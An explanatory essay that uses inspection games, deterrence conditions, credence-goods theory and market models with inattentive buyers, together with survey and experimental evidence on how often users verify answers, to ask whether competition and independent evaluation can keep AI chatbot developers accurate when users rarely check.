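# Whether competition and independent evaluation can replace users' checking of AI accuracy

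## Why accuracy may fall when users stop checking

The accuracy of an AI chatbot depends in part on how much its developer spends on improving accuracy. Users give the developer one reason to spend, because a user who looks an answer up and finds it wrong may complain or move to a rival. If users seldom look anything up, that reason weakens, and accuracy may fall unless competition between developers or testing by outsiders gives developers enough reason to keep spending.

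The Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, created more than 22,000 synthetic questions about government services, tested a range of AI models on such questions and compared their answers with the official website, gov.uk. The models were generally accurate, but with a long tail of serious errors. One small OpenAI model made two errors about Guardian's Allowance, a British payment to people who bring up a child whose parents have died. It said that a carer qualifies only as the guardian of a child who has died, and that anyone who receives other benefits for the child is ineligible. Suppose a public chatbot gave this answer to five thousand carers and almost none of them checked gov.uk. They would not apply and would never learn what they had missed, and the effect would barely show in the developer's accounts. The Open Data Institute warns that such errors could have severe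 and "likely invisible" consequences for the person asking.

*User checking* means a user's own effort to find out whether a particular answer is correct. *Developer effort* means what a developer gives up, in money, speed or convenience, to make answers more accurate. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, is an example of this trade-off. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), its data scientists and better underlying models raised the accuracy score from 76% to 90%. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and satisfaction rose when the team simulated faster ones. Users notice a delay immediately, but they may never notice an error.

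That 90% is a *measured accuracy*, the share of answers that are correct in a test, under the test's conditions. The assessors were strict and often marked down answers that covered only part of the question. The carers depend on *deployed accuracy*, the share of answers that are correct in the product people use, on the questions they ask, but outsiders mostly see measured accuracy. The two can differ even for the same model. In the Open Data Institute's test, factual accuracy dropped when models were forced to be more concise, so a score earned with long answers may not hold in a product that gives short ones.

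### The inspection game

The inspection game is a standard game-theory model of this sort of conflict. One player gains by breaking a rule, the other wants to catch violations but must spend resources on each inspection, and neither sees the other's choice before making their own. With a chatbot, the user is the inspector. Early versions of the model dealt with arms-control treaties. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, list later applications to tax, auditing and quality control in supply chains.

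For a single answer, the developer either makes the effort and gets it right or skimps and gets it wrong. Skimping saves the developer *e*, but the developer loses *R* if the user catches the error. The user loses *c* by checking, but avoids a loss of *L* if the answer is wrong. Let *e* = 2, *R* = 10, *c* = 1 and *L* = 20, all in the same unit.

| | User checks | User does not check |
|---|---|---|
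| **Developer makes the effort** | developer 0, user −1 | developer 0, user 0 |
| **Developer skimps** | developer −8, user −1 | developer +2, user −20 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer always makes the effort, the user does better never to check. If the user never checks, the developer gains 2 by skimping. If the developer always skimps, the user does better to check, giving up 1 to avoid losing 20. Once the user always checks, the developer does better to make the effort again. The game's only equilibrium is therefore a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

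Those rates follow from two equations. If the user checks a share *q* of answers, the developer gains *e* − *qR* on average by skimping and 0 by making the effort. The developer is indifferent when *q* = *e*/*R* = 2/10, or 20%. If the developer skimps on a share *p* of answers, the user loses *pL* on average by not checking and *c* by checking. The user is indifferent when *p* = *c*/*L* = 1/20, or 5%. Four fifths of the wrong answers go unchecked, so 4% of all answers are wrong and unnoticed.

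Oddly, each side's behaviour in this result depends only on the other side's payoffs. If *R* doubles to 20, checking falls to 10%, while skimping stays at 5%. Users check less because the developer has more to lose, and this cancels the extra deterrent. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew the same conclusion about crime. According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, he found that a bigger penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people commit crimes. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a matching formula for two AI models in training, one solving problems and the other auditing the solutions. The auditing rate equals the solver's gain from a bad answer divided by the gap between reward and punishment, so a harsher punishment again weakens the reason to audit.

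Whether a larger fine reduces violations depends largely on who receives it. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' version, the inspector keeps the fine, so a larger fine makes inspection more attractive and violations become rarer. A chatbot user who catches an error, however, normally collects nothing.

Easier checks reduce skimping. Halving *c* to 0.5 halves the skimping rate to 2.5%. GOV.UK Chat lowers *c* by linking its answers to the official page. Unreliable checks increase skimping. If a check exposes only half of the errors, errors must be twice as common before checking is worthwhile, and skimping rises from 5% to 10%. This is a realistic concern for anyone who asks about law or medicine without knowing what a sound answer looks like.

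### How accuracy and checking affect each other

Real users and developers may spend little time in equilibrium, because higher accuracy gives users less reason to check, which in turn gives developers less reason to work on accuracy. Suppose a better model brings the share of wrong answers down to 2%. A check now prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which is less than the 1 the user gives up by checking, so users stop. The developer can then put less effort into accuracy without risk, and errors rise until they pass 5% and checking is worthwhile again.

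Other writers have described the user's part in this loop without the algebra. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay written with AI help, Stein calls the way people relax around a reliable machine "learned carelessness." Stein grants that the habit is efficient in many settings, since verifying an answer can take longer than generating it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* makes the same point about office work, where double-checking can use up the hours the tools saved.

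*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates populations of users and developers who gradually shift towards whichever strategies have the highest payoffs. It equates trust with checking less often. Developers choose between a safe product and an unsafe one that is cheaper to make. In one set of runs, a safe product was worth 4 to a user, providing safety reduced the developer's payoff by 0.5, and the official penalty for an unsafe product was only 0.1. Developers converged on safety when checking reduced a user's payoff only slightly. When checking reduced it by 0.5, behaviour cycled. Users checked less, developers switched to unsafe products, more users became wary, and safety recovered for a while. When checking reduced it by 1, users adopted the product without checking, developers exploited them, and users then abandoned it.

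The penalty in those runs was only a fifth of the saving, so it could not have kept developers honest when checking was easy. They stayed honest because users who checked could leave. Bashir and colleagues conclude that a safe and widely used product requires both penalties that exceed the cost of safety and at least occasional checking. The model concerns safety in general, and its numbers are illustrative, but the cycle is what we would expect from the two-player game.

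In the cycle, accuracy recovers only if users notice that errors have become more common. The carer who never applies for the allowance does not notice. If users believe that 1% of answers are wrong when the true figure is 15%, they estimate that a check takes 1 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.2, so they still don't check. The 5% in the worked example is optimistic because it assumes that users know the error rate. Surveys and experiments would be needed to find out how far real users are from knowing it.

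Users are also likely to check less than would be best for them as a group, because a user who catches and reports an error does all the work of checking but shares the benefit with everyone who would have received the same answer. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) see a similar gap between private gain and shared risk among firms that deploy AI agents without verifying their work. They want governments to treat the infrastructure for verification as a public good.

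### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of being caught and the severity of the punishment. Applied to a developer, his reasoning gives a *deterrence condition*. Cutting accuracy does not pay if

*d* × *R* ≥ *e*,

where *d* is the chance that anyone finds out, *R* is the loss that results and *e* is the saving. With *R* = 10 and *e* = 2, the condition requires a detection chance of at least 20%, which is the checking rate in the game.

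Suppose that users check only 2% of answers, out of habit, and that nobody else checks. If the developer loses *R* = 10 when caught, its expected loss from skimping is 0.2, a tenth of the 2 it saves. A substitute for user checking must raise the expected loss to at least 2 while users carry on as they are. Competition could do this by raising *R*, if customers leave a developer whose errors come to light, but at a detection chance of 2%, *R* would have to reach 100. An outside evaluator would have to bring the detection chance, *d*, back up to 20%. Competition and evaluation can also work together. For example, a detection chance of 5% is enough if *R* is 40. But competition cannot deter skimping without some chance of detection, because the expected loss would be zero however large *R* was.

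Doubling the penalty *R* achieved nothing in the game because users responded by checking less. Users who check 2% of answers whatever the penalty don't respond this way, so a higher *R* still has an effect. An evaluator may have a further advantage because it can commit to a rate of testing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), a study of inspectors with a limited number of visits, finds that an inspector who can commit to the equilibrium rate gets lawful behaviour for as long as visits remain.

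The chance of detection, *d*, also depends on how many users receive the same error. For one answer to one user, *d* is that user's checking rate. If a wrong rule reaches five thousand carers and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of checking it, the chance that somebody finds the error is more than 99%. But the carer who finds it will probably just fill in the right form, and unless word spreads, the developer loses at most one customer's confidence.

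Even when an AI's errors become widely known, its provider may suffer little for a long time. New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in the autumn of 2023. Reporters tested it in 2024 and published their findings that it had told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and kept the chatbot running. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city closed it only in February 2026, after a new mayor with a budget gap looked for savings and a member of his transition team came across the reporting. *R* therefore stayed low for about two years after the errors became public.

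### What the game leaves out

In the game, all errors come from skimping, but real systems also make honest mistakes. Suppose that 3% of answers are wrong however hard the developer tries. Users respond to the total error rate, so it still settles at 5%, with skimping adding the other 2 percentage points. If a technical advance then cuts honest mistakes to 1%, the developer can skimp more and leave users no better off. If honest mistakes alone exceed 5%, a user with the payoffs above should check every answer. GOV.UK Chat would fall in that range with its measured accuracy of 90%, though many of its "inaccurate" answers were only incomplete. Honest mistakes also make it harder to penalize skimping specifically, because a caught error does not prove that the developer skimped.

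The game also leaves out professional pride. The Government Digital Service sells nothing to the people who use its assistant, yet it puts accuracy first and accepts slower answers than it would like. Pride can be treated as a reduction in *e*. If a developer's engineers would feel a shoddy answer as a loss of 2 or more, the developer gains nothing by skimping, whether or not users check. Pressure to ship a faster product raises *e*.

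Finally, not all users stop checking. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes trusting users, who care most about volume and settle into not checking, from wary users, who settle into checking the outputs that matter most. Suppose that a wrong answer causes a loss of 200 for some users and only 2 for the rest, and that the developer cannot tell them apart. The high-stakes users start to check once errors pass 0.5%. If they account for at least a fifth of all questions, their checks alone can meet the deterrence condition, and everyone else gets accurate answers without checking. If they account for only a tenth, their checks are too few and errors keep rising. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) finds a more gradual effect in a model of firms that sell services built on another company's AI. A firm works harder to verify its output when the share of high-stakes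 users is larger and when it places more value on future business.

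## How often users check, and which errors they discover anyway

With the payoffs in the inspection game, skimping is no longer worthwhile once users check 20% of answers. It is hard to tell whether real users come near that rate. Researchers who watch people use chatbots' references see little checking, but survey respondents report a good deal of it.

### Observed checking

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, and recorded how often the students hovered over a reference or clicked on it. Both rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction mostly averaged above 4 out of 5, and students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references. This was true even for Qwen, whose references had scored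 lowest for accuracy.

Twelve students are too few to establish a general rate of checking, and the systems they used date from 2025. It also isn't clear whether the study overstates or understates normal checking. The students probably checked more than usual because they were told to judge accuracy. But they had less reason to check, because they had little to lose from a wrong answer and many people can judge an explanation of why leaves change colour in autumn without looking anything up.

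Counts of clicks on references also miss users who check elsewhere. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tracked the browsing of 199 people who answered quiz questions with a chatbot's help. Excluding AI tools, only 1% of the pages they visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. Participants also had a web search button beside the chatbot, which made the links easier to ignore. Still, a developer could see almost no clicks on its references even when many of its users were checking.

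The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, surveys much larger samples but relies on what people say they do. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of respondents in 27 markets always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. According to the trade publication Press Gazette, 42% of those users say they always or often click through, with 56% in South Korea and 26% in Denmark. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* presents the 4% figure as a sign that almost nobody clicks through, but that figure includes respondents who don't use chatbots for news.

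Users also click through for reasons other than checking accuracy. Of the chatbot users who click through, 51% do so for more detail, and The Decoder reports that 44% want to verify facts. If the 44% also holds for people who click often, about 18% of those who get news from chatbots frequently click through to verify something. People who get news from chatbots are keener on news than average, so the share could well be lower among people who ask chatbots about other things.

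### Reported checking

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least once a month. They found that 94.7% said they verify answers some of the time, 3.9% said never and 1.4% said always. People most often checked by looking the matter up online, ahead of reading the chatbot's own sources, which is consistent with the browsing that Yazan and colleagues recorded. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, mostly students and frequent users, and 67.3% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. About the same share said they always verify factual content, while 36.6% said they always verify creative ideas.

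Much of the gap between these figures and the observed ones arises because surveys measure the share of people who check, while the inspection game uses the share of answers checked. Someone who looks up one answer in fifty belongs to the 94.7%. Suppose the 947 people who sometimes verify each check 5% of their answers, the 14 check everything and the 39 check nothing. If they all ask the same number of questions, they check about 6% of answers overall. At that rate the developer in the example would still gain by skimping, even though the survey result would be true.

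The wording also matters because Pyae asked about information that people were about to act on. A user who double-checks a tax rule before filing a return, but not the plot of a film, can honestly agree. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% said that important or high-stakes subjects prompt them to check.

Some people probably also say they check chatbots' answers more often than they do. In an episode of the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the Institute's news report, pointed out that respondents may misremember their behaviour and may give the answer that seems socially desirable.

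So most users check sometimes, and more when the stakes are high. The share of all answers that anyone checks is probably small, but none of these studies measures it well enough to tell whether it is closer to 2% or 20%.

### Who checks

People also differ widely in how often they check, which averages don't show. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, each participant answered six multiple-choice questions and saw the chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. They could consult any source. Eighty-two of the 199 opened pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none.

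People with little trust in chatbots were much more likely to open such pages. People who thought a question was hard for a chatbot were also more likely to open them, but to a lesser degree. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference, so people did not focus their checks on the answers that most needed them.

Pyae, by contrast, detected no link between trust and checking. He measured each with a single survey question, whereas Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did and measured trust with four questions, so their evidence is better. However, their participants surely checked more often than people do in everyday life, because the study paid a small bonus for correct answers, put a search button on every page and told participants that a browser extension was recording their visits. About 40% of them checked every answer, but only 1.4% of Warren and colleagues'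 respondents said they always do.

Checking also didn't reliably help. Participants who consulted additional AI tools were more accurate, but those who visited more ordinary web pages were not. The researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict, such as which country has the most forest per person, so a web search may do better on ordinary questions. On the study's questions, though, many checks would have failed to expose the error, so the developer would have lost nothing.

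The participants in this experiment, unlike the users in the inspection game, seem to have decided whether to check largely out of habit. This suggests that a larger penalty for errors would not simply lead them to check less. But six questions in one sitting cannot show whether habits change over months of use.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Users also discover errors without checking, when they rely on an answer and something goes wrong. How often this happens depends on the kind of question.

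Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished *search goods*, whose quality the buyer can judge before buying (as with the colour of a shirt), from *experience goods*, whose quality the buyer learns by using them (as with the taste of a restaurant meal). In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer may not learn even after using them. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased.

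*Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) lists medicine, law, financial advice and accounting as fields where clients face this problem, and where experts may provide too little or charge for services nobody needed. People now ask chatbots questions in all these fields. A dishonest surgeon who removes a healthy appendix knows it was healthy, whereas an AI developer usually doesn't know which answers are wrong. But the developer does know how much it has spent on getting them right, and users can't see that.

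Anyone can judge a chatbot's speed, tone and length of answer in a free trial, so these are close to search qualities. Its accuracy is an experience quality if using the answer shows the user whether it was right, and a credence quality if it doesn't.

| Error | What brings it to light without checking | Type of good |
|---|---|---|
| Code that will not run | An error message within seconds | Experience |
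| Code that runs but has a security hole | An attack, perhaps years later | Mostly credence |
| "The shop is open" when it is closed | A locked door | Experience |
| "The shop is closed" when it is open | Nothing, because the user stays at home | Credence |
| An invented case in a court filing | The judge or the other side looks for it | Experience, often at a high price |
| A subtly wrong drug dose | Symptoms that the patient may blame on the illness | Mostly credence |
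| A subtly wrong historical claim | Usually nothing | Credence |

The two errors about the shop are equally large, and a test would mark both as wrong, but only one of them ever annoys a customer. People tend to discover an error that makes them act, because they see what happens, while an error that makes them give up an idea usually stays hidden. The carer who never applies for Guardian's Allowance, like the shopper who stays at home, is unlikely to discover the error.

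Whether an invented citation is discovered depends largely on whether anybody has a reason to look for it. A lawyer's opponent gains by finding that a cited case does not exist, but academic authors rarely have such an opponent. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 computer science papers from 2020 to 2025 and confirmed that 604 papers contained invalid ones. The share of papers affected averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Some of these errors are older than chatbots, so AI did not cause all of them, but the papers' authors and reviewers had missed them all. In a survey of 94 researchers for the same study, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said that they did not inspect references thoroughly. Finding the invalid citations took specialised software and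 about a month's work by 16 people. An author who never learns that a reference is fictitious has no reason to complain to the company whose chatbot supplied it.

Whether users discover an error also depends on what they know. For an experiment, Warren and colleagues wrote wrong answers, one of which gave the starting dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. A pharmacist would probably notice the error on reading it, but a patient might take the tablets, feel faint and blame the illness. The same chatbot's answers can therefore be an experience good for a programmer who runs its code and a credence good when that programmer asks about a prescription.

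### Whether repeated use reveals quality

People might be able to judge an adviser after using it many times, even if they could not judge any single piece of advice. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, tested this with an algorithm whose estimates were always too low. They asked 1,263 people to estimate the number of dots in each of 16 images. Each image had far too many dots to count in the 60 seconds allowed. Participants made a guess, saw the algorithm's estimate and could then revise their guess. Closer guesses earned more money. The algorithm counted the dots in three patches near the edges of the image and scaled up the result, which gave too low a number because the dots clustered in the middle. In the opening round it suggested roughly 600 dots when there were about 1,600.

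One group received no other information. In each of the 16 rounds, this group's revised guesses were on average closer to the algorithm's estimate than their initial guesses, and they never learned to move away from it. A few participants noticed the problem and wrote afterwards that the numbers seemed too low, while another thought the algorithm was overestimating. Biermann and colleagues concluded that people treat such advice as a credence good, since repeated use had not taught them how good it was.

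Following the algorithm may often have been sensible, since most people were even worse at estimating dots, and in 14 of the 16 rounds the algorithm's estimate was better than the group's typical guess. The participants whose own guess lay between the algorithm's estimate and the truth provide stronger evidence, because they also moved towards the advice when they would have earned more by ignoring it. They couldn't tell that their own guess was more accurate without knowing the true number.

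The researchers also tried two remedies in other groups. When they explained how the algorithm worked, people relied on it less but guessed no better, and possibly worse. When they revealed the true number after each round, people relied on it less and guessed better. Part of this improvement probably came from people starting their next guess from the last true number, rather than from judging the algorithm better.

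Biermann, Horton and Walter's *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), a revised version of the paper, moves the credence-good interpretation to an appendix and warns that such results depend heavily on the task. This caution seems right, since counting dots is very different from asking a chatbot about a legal deadline, and chatbot users often do learn whether an answer worked. The experiment is most relevant to questions where users get no such feedback. For those, it gives little reason to expect that people will learn how accurate a chatbot is by using it for a long time.

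### Which errors cost the developer customers

Warren and colleagues found that a chatbot's wrong answers did almost no harm to its reputation until people learned that the answers were wrong. They showed each of 5,151 people a single chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine, right for some and wrong for others, and asked them to rate its accuracy on a five-point scale. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct. Among those who had also seen some sign of the chatbot's confidence, trust fell by an average of 1.4 points on a five-point scale when the answer turned out to be wrong.

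Users who rate a chatbot lower don't necessarily stop using it. In the same team's survey, 81% of users said they had received false or inaccurate answers in the past 30 days, and all of them were still using AI at least monthly. The survey excluded anyone who had given up on AI, so it cannot show how many people leave because of errors. But it suggests that many users put up with the errors they notice, or at most switch between chatbots.

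When users don't deliberately check answers, a developer is most likely to lose customers over errors that quickly stop the user from finishing a task and clearly come from the chatbot. Code that fails is the best example. Wrong opening hours that send someone to a closed shop are a weaker one, because the user may blame the shop for an outdated website. Errors that discourage people from doing something, or whose harm appears late and has other possible causes, will seldom affect the developer.

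These self-revealing errors can do a good deal of the work that the deterrence condition requires. Suppose that a share *s* of errors comes to light unaided and that users check a share *q* of answers. The chance of detection is then

*d* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*.

If *q* is 2% and the payoffs are the same as before (skimping saves 2 and getting caught loses 10), skimping stops being worthwhile once a little over 18% of errors become apparent without checking. That threshold seems easy to reach for a chatbot that people use mainly to write code.

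The calculation assumes that the developer makes the same effort for every kind of question. Suppose half of all questions concern code, where 90% of errors surface, and half concern medicine, where none do. If the developer must make the same effort for both, its expected loss from skimping averages about 4.6, more than twice the saving. But if it can choose its effort for each subject separately, it loses about 9 by skimping on code and only 0.2 by skimping on medicine, so it will take care over code and skimp on medicine. How far a real developer can do this depends on how much of its effort applies to all subjects. A better underlying model may improve both kinds of answer, while specialist test questions and expert reviewers improve only the subject they cover.

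Users might wrongly trust a chatbot's medical answers because the code it writes works. Biermann and colleagues tested for a similar effect by showing 302 people a mixture of images, only half of which suited the algorithm advising them. People followed its advice more closely on the images that suited it, and its good performance there did not make them trust it more on the others. However, these participants were given an explanation of how the algorithm worked and the correct answer after every round, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose normally gets neither.

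## Competition when only some buyers judge quality

Competition could keep a developer careful even if most of its users never check an answer. Suppose a minority of customers can judge accuracy and choose a product by it. These *attentive buyers* might be software companies, hospitals or unusually careful individuals. If the developer has to sell everyone the same product, and losing the attentive buyers would reduce its profit by more than it saves by skimping on accuracy, it will keep the product accurate for all its customers. Each step of this argument can fail.

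There have to be attentive buyers who can judge the answers that matter. On credence questions, including many medical ones, a buyer would have to test the product on questions with known answers, and few buyers other than large organisations are likely to do that.

For careful buyers to protect the others, the developer must also be unable to serve the two groups separately. Armstrong (2014), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, a survey of economic models in which some buyers are better informed than others, considers shops that can charge one price online, to people who compare, and another in the store, to people who don't. The online price falls to cost and the store price rises to what a monopolist would charge, so the careful shoppers no longer help the others. An AI developer could separate its customers by selling its most accurate model to businesses and a cheaper one to everyone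 else, or by working on accuracy only in subjects where customers notice errors.

Attentive buyers deter skimping only if losing them costs a developer more than skimping saves, which depends on the profit per customer. Suppose a careful developer earns 8 from each customer and skimping saves 2, as in the inspection game. A developer that skimps then earns 10 from each customer who stays. If 20% leave, it earns 0.8 × 10 = 8 per original customer, the same as if it had been careful. But if price competition has already cut the profit per customer from 8 to 2, a developer that skimps earns 4 from each customer who stays, and half of its customers would have to leave to cancel the gain. Strong price competition therefore makes attentive buyers a weaker deterrent.

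Even if attentive buyers reward careful developers, inattentive buyers may still buy from less careful ones, which can stay in business by selling only to people who can't tell the difference in quality.

### Search and ripoff externalities

Armstrong uses the term *search externality* for the effect in which inattentive buyers get a better deal as the share of attentive buyers rises. For example, a hospital might test a chatbot, find errors about drug doses and threaten to cancel its contract. If the developer then corrected the model that the public uses, the hospital would have created a search externality.

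The opposite is a *ripoff externality*, in which attentive buyers gain because others are inattentive. A bank that earns a lot from accidental overdrafts can offer everyone free accounts, which benefits customers who never overdraw. Similarly, if subscribers don't notice that an AI developer has economised on medical answers, their fees could pay for better coding tools, which programmers do notice.

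With a search externality, inattentive buyers need protection only if too few people are attentive. Armstrong points out that inattentive buyers may need protection from a ripoff externality even if they are a small minority. Attentive buyers will not push for a change in that case, because they would lose from it.

### Varian's model of sales

The standard model of a market with informed and uninformed buyers concerns price. Varian (1980) wrote *A Model of Sales* to explain why stores that sell the same goods keep changing their prices. In the model, each buyer wants one unit and will pay at most *r*. Informed buyers know every price and go to the cheapest store. Uninformed buyers pick a store at random and buy if the price is no higher than *r*. New stores open until the average profit is zero.

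No single price can last in this market. If every store charged the same price, one could cut its price slightly and win all the informed buyers. So each store draws its price at random, most often near the top or the bottom of the range. A store prices low for a chance at the informed buyers, or high to earn more from each uninformed buyer who happens to walk in.

In Varian's numerical example there is one informed buyer for every two uninformed, *r* is 1, and a store has a fixed cost of 1 and no other costs. Two stores open and charge between 0.50 and 1. At 0.50 a store is sure to sell to the informed buyer and to its own uninformed buyer, and takes in 1. At 1 it sells only to its uninformed buyer, and again takes in 1. Uninformed buyers pay 0.69 on average and informed buyers about 0.61.

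Free entry sets the number of stores in this version. To find out what more competition does, Armstrong and Chen (2007), in *Inattentive Consumers and Product Quality*, restate the model with a fixed number of sellers. If two sellers offer a product that is worth 1 to everyone and costs nothing to make, an inattentive buyer pays 0.81 on average when a fifth of buyers are attentive, 0.55 when half are, and 0.27 when four fifths are. Attentive buyers thus greatly lower the price that inattentive buyers pay, an effect called a search externality.

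Adding sellers, by contrast, shifts money from inattentive buyers to attentive ones without changing total profit. If half of the buyers are attentive, going from two sellers to four lowers the average price from 0.45 to 0.35 for attentive buyers and raises it from 0.55 to 0.65 for inattentive ones. A seller wins the attentive buyers only by undercutting every rival, which is harder with more rivals, so sellers concentrate on the buyers who don't compare. Armstrong cites a laboratory experiment by Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, with human sellers and computerised buyers, whose results came quite close to these predictions.

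### Armstrong and Chen's model of inattention to quality

In Varian's market, an inattentive buyer pays too much but still gets a sound product. In Armstrong and Chen's model, everyone sees the prices, but only a share λ of buyers can see quality. The rest assume every product is good and buy the cheapest.

Each firm chooses one price and one quality. In the paper's main example, a good product costs 1 to make and is worth 2 to a buyer, while a bad one costs nothing to make and is worth nothing. Armstrong and Chen call it cheating when a firm sells the bad product at a positive price.

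Firms randomise here for much the same reason as in Varian's model. If they all sold good products at cost, one of them could switch to the bad product, charge slightly less than 1 and win every inattentive buyer. If they all sold bad products for nothing, one could switch to the good product and charge attentive buyers up to 2. In the symmetric equilibrium, where every firm follows the same strategy, each firm draws its price at random and sells the bad product if the price is below a threshold and the good product if it is above.

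With two firms and half the buyers attentive, prices run from 0.59 to 2 and the threshold is 1.41. Each firm cheats 59% of the time. Inattentive buyers always take the cheaper offer, so they get a good product only if both firms are honest, which happens 17% of the time. On average, they lose 0.61 by taking part in the market. Attentive buyers gain 0.26, but would gain 1 if all buyers were attentive. Inattentive buyers therefore harm attentive ones too, because an honest firm can charge more when its rival may be cheating.

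When there are many sellers, about half of them cheat, whatever the share of attentive buyers. A firm that cheats makes a sale only if no rival offers a lower price, which at the threshold price means that every rival is honest. A firm that sells the good product at the top price of 2 makes a sale only if every rival cheats, since attentive buyers would otherwise find a good product for less. If *P* is the chance that a firm cheats and there are *N* firms, these two events have probabilities (1 − *P*)^(*N*−1) and *P*^(*N*−1). The two strategies must earn the same profit, or firms would all choose the more profitable one. When *N* is large, even a small gap between *P* and 1 − *P* makes one probability many times bigger than the other, so profits can be equal only if *P* is close to one half.

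Armstrong and Chen's equation for *P* gives these figures when the good product costs 1 and is worth 2:

| Share of attentive buyers | Chance that a firm cheats, 2 firms | 3 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 53% | 50% |
| 75% | 29% | 38% | 47% |
| 90% | 11% | 26% | 44% |

In the bottom row, more competition means more cheating even though nine in ten buyers are attentive, which counts against the argument that a few careful customers protect the rest. An inattentive buyer gets a good product 79% of the time with two firms, 41% with three and 0.3% with ten, because one cheat among the ten is enough to undercut all the honest firms. A buyer who gets a bad product loses little money on the purchase, since competition drives the price of bad products towards zero. But someone who relies on a wrong answer about a benefit or a medicine loses much more than the price of the chatbot.

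Making more buyers attentive always reduces cheating in this model, but it can leave buyers worse off. When very few are attentive, a small increase in their number raises prices by more than it improves quality.

Taken literally, "price alone" doesn't describe very well how people choose an AI product. Many chatbots are free, so people can't choose between them on price. Armstrong and Chen say that their model suits things people buy rarely, such as life insurance, because a low price in the model always means a bad product and frequent buyers would learn to avoid low prices. People use chatbots every day. The cheat's product in the model is also worthless, whereas a chatbot whose maker skimps on accuracy is still useful for many things.

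The model fits AI better if "price" stands for everything a user can judge immediately. A developer that saves on accuracy can spend the money on speed, a pleasant tone or a more generous free version, and win the users who choose by those features. Daily use doesn't necessarily correct them on credence questions. Users wouldn't learn to distrust a fast, friendly chatbot the way regular shoppers might learn to distrust a very cheap appliance, and speed and friendliness may not be warning signs anyway, since a good developer can be both fast and accurate. The figure of one half is therefore not a forecast for AI companies, but the finding that a crowded market leaves room for sellers who ignore attentive buyers still applies.

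The model also depends on each firm making a single offer. If firms could sell a good product to attentive buyers and a bad one to the rest, they would compete for each group separately. One reason a firm might avoid this, Armstrong and Chen suggest, is that seeing two prices side by side might lead an inattentive buyer to ask what the difference is. AI developers commonly offer several models at different prices, which gives their customers the same reason to ask.

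### Reputation and the price of honesty

Firms in these models operate for only one round and have no reputation to lose. A real developer hopes to stay in business, and in 1981 two economists worked out when that hope is enough to keep a seller honest.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) assumes that buyers can't see quality before they buy, but that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and never buys from it again. Even this is not enough to keep the firm honest if the price only just covers its costs, because it then loses no profit by giving up future sales and gains from cheating once. Honesty is more profitable only if the price exceeds the costs that the firm could recover by closing down, and by enough that the future profits are worth more than the one-off gain from cheating.

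The condition is easy to write down for a firm whose sales stay constant. Let *m* be its profit per period when honest, *e* the extra profit from skimping, and *r* the interest rate per period. The future profits of an honest firm are worth *m*/*r* today. If the chance that customers find out in any one period is *d*, skimping does not pay when

*d* × *m*/*r* ≥ *e*.

This is the deterrence condition, with the value of future business in place of the loss *R*. In Klein and Leffler's case, the chance of discovery, *d*, is 1. If skimping saves 2 and the interest rate is 5%, a profit of 0.1 per period is then enough to keep the firm honest. The firm needs a profit of 0.5 if the chance of discovery is 20%, and 5 if it is 2%. Reputation therefore requires a higher profit when errors take longer to come to light.

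*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro 1983) reaches a similar result and adds that the higher price repays what a firm spent on building its reputation. An earlier model, in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro 1982), shows that even when no seller cheats, relying on reputation leaves quality below the level that fully informed buyers would get, because buyers take time to notice an improvement and the seller's reward comes late.

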